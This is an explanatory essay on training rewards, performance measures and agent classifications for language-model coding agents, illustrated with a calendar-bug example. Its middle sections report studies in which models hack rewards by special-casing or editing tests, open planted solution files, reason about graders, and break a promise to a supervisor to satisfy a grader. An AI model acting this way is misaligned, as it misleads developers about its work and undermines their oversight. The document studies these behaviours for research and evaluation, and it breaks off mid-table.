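When developers train the language model to score highly on $r$, they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the raters' comparisons themselves. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains that the model then learns a reward implicitly. In symbols, it is

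$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from and $\beta$ a constant. Someone looking for the measure in such a system will not find a separate program that computes it.

How this reward ranks the runs depends on what the raters see. If they see only the closing messages, they will probably prefer "all 40 tests pass" to a report of 38 passes and a complaint about the other two. With a reward of 2 for run B and 1 for run A, the formula predicts that 73% of raters prefer B. Raters who try a few dates in the calendar will prefer A. *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a 2026 essay, pairs each kind of training signal with a typical failure, and the failure it pairs with human approval is flattery.

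For a checkable task reward, a program takes the place of the rater. In the training environments that Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes, the agent receives a software project as it stood at some past date, along with a description of a problem. After the run, the environment applies hidden tests to the final state of the project. A simple version of the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test passes on the final files} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

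This training signal comes closest of the three to a textbook performance measure, because it scores the state of the environment. But the score depends on only a small number of tests. On the calendar program's 40 tests, run B gets 1 and runs A and C get 0. Rewarding the share of tests passed still puts B first, with B at 1.00, A at 0.95 and C at 0.925. Run B is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to track.

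Many tasks have no tests, so developers often have a second language model judge the result against a list of criteria. *Four LLM loss functions* predicts different failures from these two training signals. Training on automatic checks should produce something like a literal-minded genie, which satisfies the check by any available means. A language-model judge can roughly follow the intention behind a request, so training with one should reduce this literalism, but the model may learn to deceive the judge on work too hard for it to assess. The essay offers this as a rule of thumb, and developers mix the signals in practice.

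### Standards outside the reward

The developer's request was to fix the date-handling bug so that all 40 tests pass. With two wrong tests, no run can satisfy both halves of it honestly. The word "so" suggests that the tests were a way of checking the repair, which counts against run B. Choosing between A and C depends on how sure the agent can be about the dates. Perhaps the company follows a billing rule under which February always ends on the 28th, and let $q$ be the probability of that. If the right calendar is worth 10 points, the wrong one nothing, and an interruption costs the developer 1 point, then the expected scores are

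$$\text{A: } 10(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{C: } 10 - 1 = 9$$

Asking is better whenever $q$ exceeds 10%. Run C passes the fewest tests, but it may still be the rational choice because gathering information before acting can be rational, as it is when one looks before crossing a road.

The company that developed the model also has views, and some companies publish theirs. Lecture slides from UC San Diego point students to two such documents, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These guide training and describe how the model should behave in use. They are unusual as performance measures because they mostly score conduct, for instance by asking for honesty. The textbook advises against scoring conduct. The conflict shrinks if the environment includes people. After a misleading report, for example, the developer believes that the bug is gone, and a performance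 measure can score that belief as part of the state of the world.

An outside grader applies a standard of its own after the run. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 programming tasks. A leaky evaluator, one that a program can fool, supplied the reward, and a strict evaluator only audited the results. For $n$ submissions $s_j$ with test cases $C_j$, the two pass rates are

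$$\rho_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} E_{\text{leaky}}(s_j, C_j) \qquad \rho_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} E_{\text{strict}}(s_j, C_j)$$

The gap $\rho_L - \rho_S$ is a natural estimate of reward hacking only if every run that passes the strict evaluator also passes the leaky one. That condition fails in the calendar example. Of the three runs, the 40 tests pass only B, and a grader with the correct dates passes only A. The gap is therefore zero, even though the tests and the grader give different results for both A and B.

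| Measure | Order of the runs |
|---|---|
| Prediction loss | None that depends on the outcome |
| Preference reward, raters see only the closing messages | Probably B, A, C |
| Preference reward, raters also try the calendar | Probably A, C, B |
| Reward for passing all 40 tests | B first, A and C equal |
| Goal in the prompt | A or C first, depending on $q$; B last |
| Written specification | A and C ahead of B |
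| Outside grader with the correct dates | A first, B and C equal |

The textbook leaves the choice among these to whoever does the analysis, since the measure comes from outside the agent. The developer should judge the coding agent by the outcome she cares about, a calendar with correct dates. But averaging this outcome over time can hide differences between agents. *Intelligent Agents* points out that a steady, mediocre cleaner can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that works in energetic bursts with long breaks. Similarly, an agent that makes small mistakes every day can have the same average score as one that is excellent until it deletes the project.

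The training reward is the natural first guess at the performance measure for predicting what the agent will do, because that reward shaped the policy. This guess assumes that an agent trained on a reward goes on to pursue it, which is disputed.

### Training on whole runs

Preference training usually treats a response as a single decision. Zhang and colleagues write it as a degenerate decision process with one step. The model receives a prompt, produces a response $a$, and the episode ends. Training maximizes

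$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(a) \,\right]$$

An agent in a tool loop faces a partially observable decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives only an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$. Its action $a_t$ then influences the next state, which the environment draws from $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. For the coding agent, the state includes every file in the project and, in training, the hidden tests, while the observation may be a single file. The quantity to maximize now covers the whole run $\tau$:

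$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\, R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_{T-1} \right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The reward may arrive only when the task is complete, or smaller rewards may mark progress. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a success on the third call counts as 0.98 and one on the thirtieth as 0.75. This slightly favors short routes, including dishonest ones.

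The simplest training method, REINFORCE, samples several runs and changes the parameters in the direction

$$\big(R(\tau) - b\big)\; \nabla_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the context at step $t$ and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of the sampled runs. Suppose the sample consists of runs A, B and C and a fourth run that broke something, and the reward is 1 for passing all 40 tests. The average is 0.25, so run B gets a weight of +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. Every action in run B becomes more likely, including useful ones such as reading the date function first. That is how an action with no reward of its own can gain from a later success. But the special-casing also becomes more likely, while the honest repair and the question to the developer become less likely.

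Multi-step training, unlike pretraining, selects behaviour for its consequences, or at least for those that affect the reward. The agent's actions change the files, the files determine the reward, and the reward changes the policy. Whether the resulting agent *chooses* its actions to obtain the reward is a separate question.

### Is the reward the agent's goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that many people misread what a reward does when they assume that it is, more or less by definition, the agent's performance measure. In the formula above, the reward multiplies a parameter update. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions, and those need not involve any thought of reward.

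Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is presumably running computations about trash and cans as it does this, so the training strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns that the button drives its training, it has no particular reason to seize the button. Pressing it would only train the robot to press buttons, and then less trash would end up in the can.

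Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want high reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a red goal object, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking that object and seeking red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most of the humans it produced pursue other things. Theorems guarantee that certain learning methods converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent explores every option, which no real agent does.

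The essay has two weaknesses when applied to language models. It deals with a family of training methods that includes REINFORCE, and Turner had not yet worked out what happens when training begins from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before it receives its first reward. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will check, and this helps, then by Turner's logic training will strengthen that reasoning. The general claim is also disputed. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods.

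Reward hacking alone does not identify an agent's performance measure. An agent that aims only to pass tests would produce run B, and so would an agent that aims for reward and expects to get it by passing tests. Telling them apart requires changing what the agent believes about the reward and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

There is good evidence that models come to reason about graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) at OpenAI examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about grading and oversight in general, including on ordinary capability tests, and more often searched its surroundings for a grader. Successful reward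 hacking remained very rare in the training environments over the same period, so a model can evidently reason about a grader without exploiting it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran the more decisive kind of experiment. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

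A late o3 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in its training) broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively little.

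To check the method, the researchers also built models known to favor the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right one, although on three of four evaluations the user-pleasing model appeared to side slightly with the grader. The o3 result comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also warn that a model may recall the invented documents less reliably in complicated settings. Still, the 78-point gap is strong evidence that rewards have some effect on what a model aims at.

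This evidence does not quite refute Turner, who calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it *reliably* prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Højmark and colleagues report one such case, in which a user asks for an odd number, visible metadata indicates that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user. But they say they picked such transcripts for effect. On tests designed to elicit this behaviour, the o3 checkpoints often aimed their final action at the grader, but not reliably (39% to 42% of cases). The method also does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

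*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, makes a different objection. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Yet nostalgebraist used the model almost daily and did not see it cheat. A model that pursued reward everywhere would be nearly useless, because it would keep looking for answer keys that do not exist. The essay suggests that many annoying behaviours are reflexes left over from training that persist even when the user makes clear they are unwelcome.

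A researcher on the belief experiments replied that nostalgebraist gives personal experience too much weight, and that other users regularly meet reward hacking in ordinary coding work. Their positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, since nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but doubts that this carries over to all ordinary use. OpenAI found reasoning about oversight in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent. This is consistent with a strong dependence on context, although such counts miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

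The training reward is therefore a useful clue to how the coding agent will behave in situations that resemble training. A request to make a list of failing tests pass resembles training very closely. But when the developer asks how to organize the calendar's settings page, the same agent may not act as if it were trying to satisfy a grader.

### Measured rates of reward hacking

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turns the situation of runs A, B and C into a benchmark. It alters the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, either by changing one expected value or by adding a test that contradicts another. The model is instructed to follow the description and to stop if the tests are flawed. An honest solution therefore fails the tests, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

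GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests when the tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in large software projects. On short, self-contained problems with one changed value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models also wrote special cases, as in run B, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal.

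Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used a different temptation. They placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests inside each of 89 command-line tasks, and recorded automatically whether an agent opened those files. They also varied the warning. The percentages are the shares of runs in which the agent opened at least one of the files:

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Hint at an information leak | "Do not open solution or test files" | "Do not read this folder" |
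|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates the misconduct. The notice describes the folder's contents but does not forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user what it had read and offered to redo the work without it. The second column is more informative, because a developer can always ask an agent not to cheat but rarely knows which shortcut to rule out. The figures count only cheating that involved the planted files.

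A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another, so a model does not seem to have a single propensity to cheat that shows up on every test. Roth and colleagues ran four of these models, all but Gemini, on ImpossibleBench and found cheating rates of 78% to 100%. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

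Other 2026 studies have found equally wide ranges. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest shortcut rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. A warning lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points on average. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) covers 1,300 very long software runs. In 10.2% of them, the agent submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The checks caught all of these attempts, so none earned a reward.

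Roth and colleagues found that models cheat more often on harder tasks. Gui gave models 20 hard problems from large projects in an environment stripped of the answers. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui attributes this habit to training environments that did leak the answers. That is plausible, but the experiment observed only finished models, so it could not show where the habit came from. Some evidence links cheating to reinforcement learning in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of it with additional reinforcement learning. This is one pair of models on one benchmark, and the survey calls the comparison suggestive.

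How often an agent cheats depends on its instructions and environment as well as on the model. On the short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing only the instructions. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues also made run C possible by letting the agent end a run by flagging the task for a human. With this option, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

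## Classifying the agent by type

Russell and Norvig sort agents into five designs by how the agent program chooses an action. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) briefly describes each one. A simple reflex agent responds only to its current percept, using rules of the form "if this holds, do that". A model-based reflex agent keeps an internal record of the environment's state and updates it with new percepts. A goal-based agent picks actions that lead to a stated goal, often by searching or planning ahead. A utility-based agent compares outcomes with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. A learning agent improves with experience, using one component to evaluate its results and another to change how it acts.

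A vacuum cleaner that sucks up dirt when it detects any and otherwise moves is a simple reflex agent. One that stops once it has recorded two clean squares is model-based. These are types of program, and different programs can produce the same behaviour. A utility-based cleaner that calculated the value of every plan could make exactly the same moves as the reflex one. Classifying a system therefore requires looking inside it, which is fairly easy for a harness, because it is ordinary code, but hard for a network, whose parameters aren't labelled as goals or utilities.

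### One network, five types

Suppose the developer changes only the coding agent's harness, not its network. Each version in the table keeps what the version above it added.

| Change to the harness | What the model receives on each call | Textbook type |
|---|---|---|
| No history | General instructions and the latest tool result | Simple reflex |
| Running notes | Also its own notes on the state of the project | Model-based reflex |
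| Stated goal | Also the developer's request | Goal-based |
| Scorer | The same, but the harness asks for four drafts and applies the best | Utility-based |
| Stored lessons | Also lessons from earlier sessions | Learning |

Without history, the model's context contains the test report on one call and, after the model requests the date function, only that function on the next. Nothing in the context now indicates what is wrong with the code, so the model may well ask to run the tests. That brings back the report and leads to another request for the same file. If the developer also removes the randomness from sampling, identical contexts produce identical requests, and the agent repeats this loop until the harness stops it. "Simple" describes the agent's inputs, not its computation. In a single call, the network can write pages of reasoning about the function, whereas the vacuum cleaner has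 only four rules.

Running notes avoid this circularity. They might read "three tests fail, all at the end of a month; date function edited, tests not yet rerun". A full transcript, like the one Codex sends, also gives the model access to the past, but it doesn't quite record the present. After an edit, the transcript contains the function's old text and the change to it, so the network has to work out what the file now contains. A model-based agent also needs to know how its actions change the environment, and the coding agent has that knowledge only in its parameters.

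Because every context includes the developer's request, the same notes can lead to different actions. If the request is to explain the failures and change nothing, the agent should leave the files alone. But a goal in the context is limited evidence of a goal-based design. The network may consider which edits would achieve the goal, or it may simply have learned that edits usually follow requests to make tests pass, which would be a reflex rule with a very long condition. Both produce the same run on the date bug, but they behave differently when the usual action doesn't help. For example, if tests fail only because the test machine's clock shows the wrong year, an agent that considers outcomes would not edit the code.

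In the version with a scorer, the harness asks the model for four drafts of an edit. The scorer, which could be a second language model, estimates the probability that each draft is correct, and the estimates are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. If a correct edit is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, each estimate is also the draft's expected utility $u(d_i)$, and the harness applies

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d_i \in \{d_1, d_2, d_3, d_4\}} u(d_i) = d_3, \qquad u(d_3) = 0.9$$

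A draft picked at random would have an expected utility of 0.5. The system as a whole is utility-based, but the harness does all of the explicit maximizing, in about one line of code. The network produced four drafts without comparing them, and would have produced the same four if the harness had applied the worst one. A developer who sees the system reliably pick high-scoring edits therefore learns something about the harness but very little about the network. If the network instead listed four repairs in its reasoning and chose one there, it would be making the selection itself, though its choice might not follow from the comparison it wrote.

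The harness also maximizes only over the options on its list. Suppose each score were instead the share of the 40 tests that pass after the edit. Leaving the files alone would score 37/40, or 0.925, which beats the best draft. The harness would still apply that draft, leaving one more test failing than before, because its list doesn't include "change nothing".

A scorer can make misconduct more common or rarer without any change to the network. Suppose one draft in ten special-cases the failing tests, independently of the others, and the scorer ranks such drafts above honest ones. With a single draft, the agent special-cases the tests 10% of the time. With four, the probability that the harness applies such a draft is

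$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

If the scorer instead recognizes special cases and ranks drafts containing them last, it selects such a draft only when all four drafts contain one, which happens $0.1^4 = 0.01\%$ of the time.

It is debatable whether stored lessons amount to learning, since the model's parameters never change. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, which had a "Tell" operation for adding a fact to a permanent store. Language models have no real equivalent. In the paper's example, a user tells a model that Costin Bădică, one of the co-authors, is the new head of Google. The model can write him a welcome email in that session, but the next user's session is unaffected. Further training could store the fact permanently, but at considerable cost and with side effects.

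The model alone does not learn, but a system that combines it with a harness that reloads a file of lessons can. The file is an imperfect substitute for learning in the network, because the model may not follow a lesson and the file may accumulate contradictory ones. Running the agent on the same tasks with and without the file can show whether it has learned anything. Higher scores do not necessarily mean better work, however. If the component that evaluates results only counts passing tests, the agent may record that editing the tests is the quickest way to pass them.

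### How surveys have replaced the scheme

Most recent surveys of language-model agents keep some of the textbook's vocabulary but sort the systems differently. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential survey. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, January 2026) and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) are more formal. The Leiden textbook by van Duijn and colleagues offers another scheme.

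| Survey | Keeps | Drops | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Sensors, decisions and actuators | The five designs, and any performance measure in the definition of an agent | Five historical stages; a framework of brain, perception and action |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | States, observations and a policy | The five designs and the reward | Memory, tools and a reasoning step before each action |
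| Guo and colleagues | A loop between agent and environment, with a goal from outside | The five designs | Six parts of a harness; types by application |
| van Duijn and colleagues | Goals, rewards and learning from experience | The five designs | Five interaction styles |

Xi and colleagues divide the history of agents into five stages: symbolic agents, which reason with explicit logical rules; reactive agents; agents trained by reinforcement learning; agents that transfer what they have learned between tasks; and agents built on language models. The stages work as a history but not as a classification, because they are defined by different properties. "Reactive" describes how an agent selects actions, "reinforcement learning" how it acquired its policy, and "language model" what it consists of, so the coding agent without history could be all three.

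Xi and colleagues also check language models against four properties that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed for agents in the 1990s: autonomy, reactivity, initiative and social ability. Initiative is hard to attribute to a language model because predicting the next token does not obviously involve any intention. Xi and colleagues respond by citing evidence that models internally represent the intentions of whoever wrote a text. But a model can represent a writer's intentions without sharing them, so this is weak evidence that the model has intentions of its own.

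Arunkumar and colleagues write an agent as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T}, \pi \rangle$ of states, observations, memory, tools and a policy. At each step $t$, the system goes through the following cycle:

$$O_t = \Phi(S_t), \qquad M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

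As before, the agent observes only a part $O_t$ of the state $S_t$. For the coding agent, the function $\mu$ updates the notes $M_t$ with this observation, the previous reasoning $Z_{t-1}$ and the feedback $E_{t-1}$ from the last action. The model then writes new reasoning $Z_t$ and requests an action $A_t$. Making reasoning a separate step in the cycle improves on the textbook's scheme, which has no obvious place for several pages of text between a percept and an action.

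The tuple has no reward, though Arunkumar and colleagues present it as part of a partially observable decision process, which normally includes one. Feedback does not replace the reward. A report of 40 passes can enter the cycle as $E_t$, but nothing in the formalism ranks it above a report of 37. An honest repair and a special-cased one fit the cycle equally well, so one can use it to describe what an agent did but not to judge whether the agent was rational. The survey covers evaluation separately, under cost, latency, accuracy, security and stability. That is compatible with the textbook, where the measure also comes from outside the agent, as long as the reader adds a measure.

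The same survey calls language-model agents a third paradigm, after symbolic agents and reinforcement learning agents, in which developers write prompts and connect tools instead of training policies. This contrast is already blurred because developers now train models inside tool loops. Guo and colleagues describe how planning, checking and error recovery are moving from the harness into the model's parameters. As that happens, reading the harness code will reveal less about an agent's type.

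Guo and colleagues define an agent both by function and by construction. The functional definition covers systems that perceive, keep track of state, decide, act and adapt to feedback in pursuit of a task objective. It excludes a single model call and a fixed script. The definition by construction describes an agent as a pair $\langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$ of a model and a harness.

The harness $\mathcal{H}$ has six parts: an interface for observations, a context manager, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. The coding agent's notes belong in the store, its scorer in the verification layer, and the choice among four drafts in the control loop. This breakdown is more useful than the label "utility-based" for finding a fault, because a developer can see which part to inspect.

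This scheme treats the goal as an input to each run rather than a component of the agent. That suits the coding agent in one respect, since the same system can fix a bug and later write documentation. But it also makes every agent goal-conditioned by definition, so "goal-based" no longer distinguishes one agent from another. The scheme also has no place for a goal that training has left in the network. If the developer wants correct dates but the coding agent tends to satisfy graders, the formalism includes the developer's goal and omits the agent's conflicting one.

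Van Duijn and colleagues describe the agent in reinforcement-learning terms, which brings the reward back into the description. They distinguish five interaction styles by how the harness prompts the model and whether the model's parameters change. In three of them, the prompt is a plain query, a query with worked examples, or a query with an instruction to reason step by step. In a self-reflection harness, outside code revises the prompt from call to call and may prompt the model to generate and evaluate options. In reinforcement finetuning, results from the agent's runs also change the parameters.

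These styles group systems differently from the textbook's designs. The three styles with fixed prompts could all be simple reflex agents, while the self-reflection style covers the versions of the coding agent with notes, with a goal and with a scorer. The styles also fit poorly with the Leiden book's own definition of an agent, which requires it to adapt its policy to feedback. Someone who types one query into a model and reads the answer is using the first style, but this setup has no agent under that definition. The scheme is more useful for choosing a prompting and training method than for identifying what an agent compares before it acts.

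### The dispute over the older theory

Some researchers object to this turnover because a large body of theory about agents already exists, much of it on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. A BDI agent keeps separate data structures for its beliefs about the world, the outcomes it wants and the actions it has committed to. The agent keeps each intention until it achieves it, finds it impossible or adopts a more important one, so it doesn't replan from scratch at every step.

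Botti argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems, and that people who miss the connection will repeat old mistakes. The claim about the name is plausible, since the coding agent fits the definitions of the 1990s. A thermostat, one of Botti's own examples, fits them too, so meeting an old definition does not show that the old results apply to coding agents. For example, a BDI agent stays committed to an intention because its program makes it do so, whereas the coding agent can write "I will repair the date function" in its notes and drop the plan on the next call. Botti acknowledges that language models add flexibility and a breadth of knowledge that agents with fixed libraries of plans lacked. Bădică and colleagues agree about the buzzwords, but add that the meaning of "agent" is shifting, since programmers used to write an agent's beliefs,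 goals and plans explicitly and now mostly do not.

In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) make the more practical proposal of starting with a traditional agent and letting a language model handle particular parts. The traditional agent holds the goal and checks the result, and the model works out how to reach the goal. Their main reason is that nobody can guarantee what a language model will do with a given input. When asked to book travel to a conference, it may choose sensible flights one time and, the next time, a return flight on the morning of the conference's last day because that flight is on sale. They consider a bad action worse than none, since other agents may build on it before anyone notices, whereas an agent that gets stuck can ask the user.

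This argument does not depend on how often models make mistakes, so better models do not refute it. But it is limited by how much of the goal someone can put into a check. Much of the goal can be checked in the calendar program. A traditional outer program could refuse every edit to the test file and compare the repaired function with a trusted calendar for every possible starting date, which is feasible because the Gregorian calendar repeats after 400 years, or 146,097 days. A function that special-cased three dates would fail this check. If the developer instead asks for a clearer settings page, there is no comparable list of right answers, and the outer program can guarantee only things such as which files the agent may change.

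Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025), in *Agentic AI*, a review of 90 studies, by contrast object to describing language-model systems with schemes from symbolic AI, such as BDI or a loop of perceiving, planning, acting and reflecting. They call this "conceptual retrofitting". They argue that the shared words create a false sense of continuity, because symbolic systems run planning algorithms on explicit representations, while language-model systems work by random generation and prompts.

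The objection holds when someone infers a mechanism from a word. A heading that reads "Plan" in the coding agent's notes does not show that any planning algorithm ran, or that the agent will follow the steps listed under it. The objection is much weaker against the textbook's definition of a rational agent, which relates percepts, actions and scores without specifying a mechanism. Abou Ali and Dornaika also place Markov decision processes in the symbolic lineage, but a Markov decision process only describes states, actions, transitions and rewards. It can describe a problem solved by a table of rules or by a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which they themselves treat as a bridge between the lineages.

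The two lineages are less separate than the review suggests when it calls their mechanisms fundamentally incompatible. The coding agent with a scorer already combines them, because a neural network writes the drafts and an explicit algorithm chooses among them. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) draws on symbolic AI and cognitive science to organize such systems. Abou Ali and Dornaika end by recommending hybrids, which is sensible advice but hard to reconcile with the claim of incompatibility.

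Gardner and Baulin question the concept of an agent altogether. Besides their doubts about boundaries, they argue that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to a mathematical account of the network's operations, and that many properties in definitions of agency are hard to measure. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things. They call systems like the coding agent merely "agentic", meaning that such systems give an impression of agency. The "agentic" category therefore depends partly on the observer, and a friendlier interface could move a program into it without changing what the program does.

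Their strongest complaint, about measurement, applies to the textbook's types. "Goal-based" means little until someone specifies which change in the goal should change which action. But the mathematical account is not a practical replacement. Using it to predict the coding agent's next edit is possible in principle, but requires carrying out all the network's multiplications, which amounts to running the network. "It is trying to make the tests pass" is less exact, but a developer can use it before the run starts and can find out if it is wrong. Gardner and Baulin accept that the agent framing is a useful heuristic and caution against abandoning it before a well-tested alternative exists.

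### What to record

Much of this dispute is about whether a word such as "memory" or "intention" refers to the same mechanism in old and new systems. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) check this mechanism by mechanism across ten older architectures, eight general frameworks for running agents and forty-two specialized systems. For each mechanism, they record the state it uses, what controls it, what triggers it, what persists, what happens on failure, what it learns and how it manages resources. They then grade how deeply a modern system implements the older idea, from D0 for a resemblance only to D4 for a mechanism that adjusts with experience.

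BDI commitment shows how the grades work, because a coding agent's notes could contain the same intention, such as repairing the date function, at D2, D3 or D4. If the model is free to ignore the intention, it is a stored record and reaches D2. If the harness blocks edits to other files until two repairs have failed, and then makes the agent reconsider, a trigger enforces the commitment, which reaches D3. If the harness also adjusts the required number of failed repairs based on earlier sessions, the mechanism reaches D4.

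Fan and Lan conclude that modern agents have adopted many of the older mechanisms to very different depths, often without any sign of direct borrowing. They find that mostly the links between mechanisms are missing, such as the link between a lasting intention and the rules for reconsidering it. These findings partly support both Botti, because the old designs still contain ideas worth testing, and Abou Ali and Dornaika, because systems with similar labels often work differently. The grades are provisional because no second person had coded the systems independently and each grade reflects the deepest example found, not the typical one. Fan and Lan also do not claim that the older mechanisms would improve performance.

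Their seven entries make a good record for classifying a system, but they omit the goal and the score, which the textbook's types depend on. For the coding agent with a scorer and stored lessons, a completed record might look like this:

| Entry | The coding agent |
|---|---|
| State | The project files, the notes and the developer's request |
| Control | The model writes four drafts; the harness applies the one with the highest score |
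| Trigger | The model requests an edit |
| Persistence | Notes last for one session; lessons last until someone deletes them |
| Failure | After two edits that break tests, the harness restores the files and asks the developer |
| Learning | Lessons enter the context; the parameters stay fixed |
| Resources | Four drafts per edit and at most 30 calls per session |
| Goal and score | The developer writes the request; the scorer estimates whether a draft is correct |

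The record should also name the exact versions of the model and the harness, and state how the reader knows each entry. Reading the harness code is good evidence for the control entry, while a diagram with a box marked "planner" is poor evidence for any entry. Whether the network itself compares outcomes while it writes a draft may have to be recorded as unknown. The textbook type comes last, as shorthand for the entries, and needs revising when they change. If an update removes the scorer, the agent is no longer utility-based in any way a reader can see in the code. If that scorer was the one that preferred special-cased drafts, removing it would also lower the rate of special-casing from 34% back to 10%, even though the model name would stay the same.

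## Testing whether choices fit a utility function

The harness code does not show whether the network itself compares outcomes, but one can test its choices from outside. Economists have long done this with people by offering someone many choices and checking whether a single utility function fits all their decisions. A tester infers this function from what the agent chooses, so it can differ from the performance measure the developer set in advance. For example, a coding agent that always preferred special-casing the tests to writing a correct calendar could make perfectly consistent choices and still be a bad agent by the developer's measure.

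### The axioms and the theorem

When two of the calendar program's tests are wrong, the coding agent can bring about three outcomes: the repair (correct dates but two failing tests), the question (unchanged files and a message to the developer) and the special case (40 passing tests, with the bug still there). It may also face gambles, such as an edit that is equally likely to end in the repair or the special case. Decision theorists call these gambles lotteries, and count a certain outcome as a lottery too. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions on preferences over lotteries, and textbooks now usually present these conditions as four axioms. Here $L \succ M$ means that the agent prefers $L$ to $M$.

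| Axiom | Requirement | How the coding agent could violate it |
|---|---|---|
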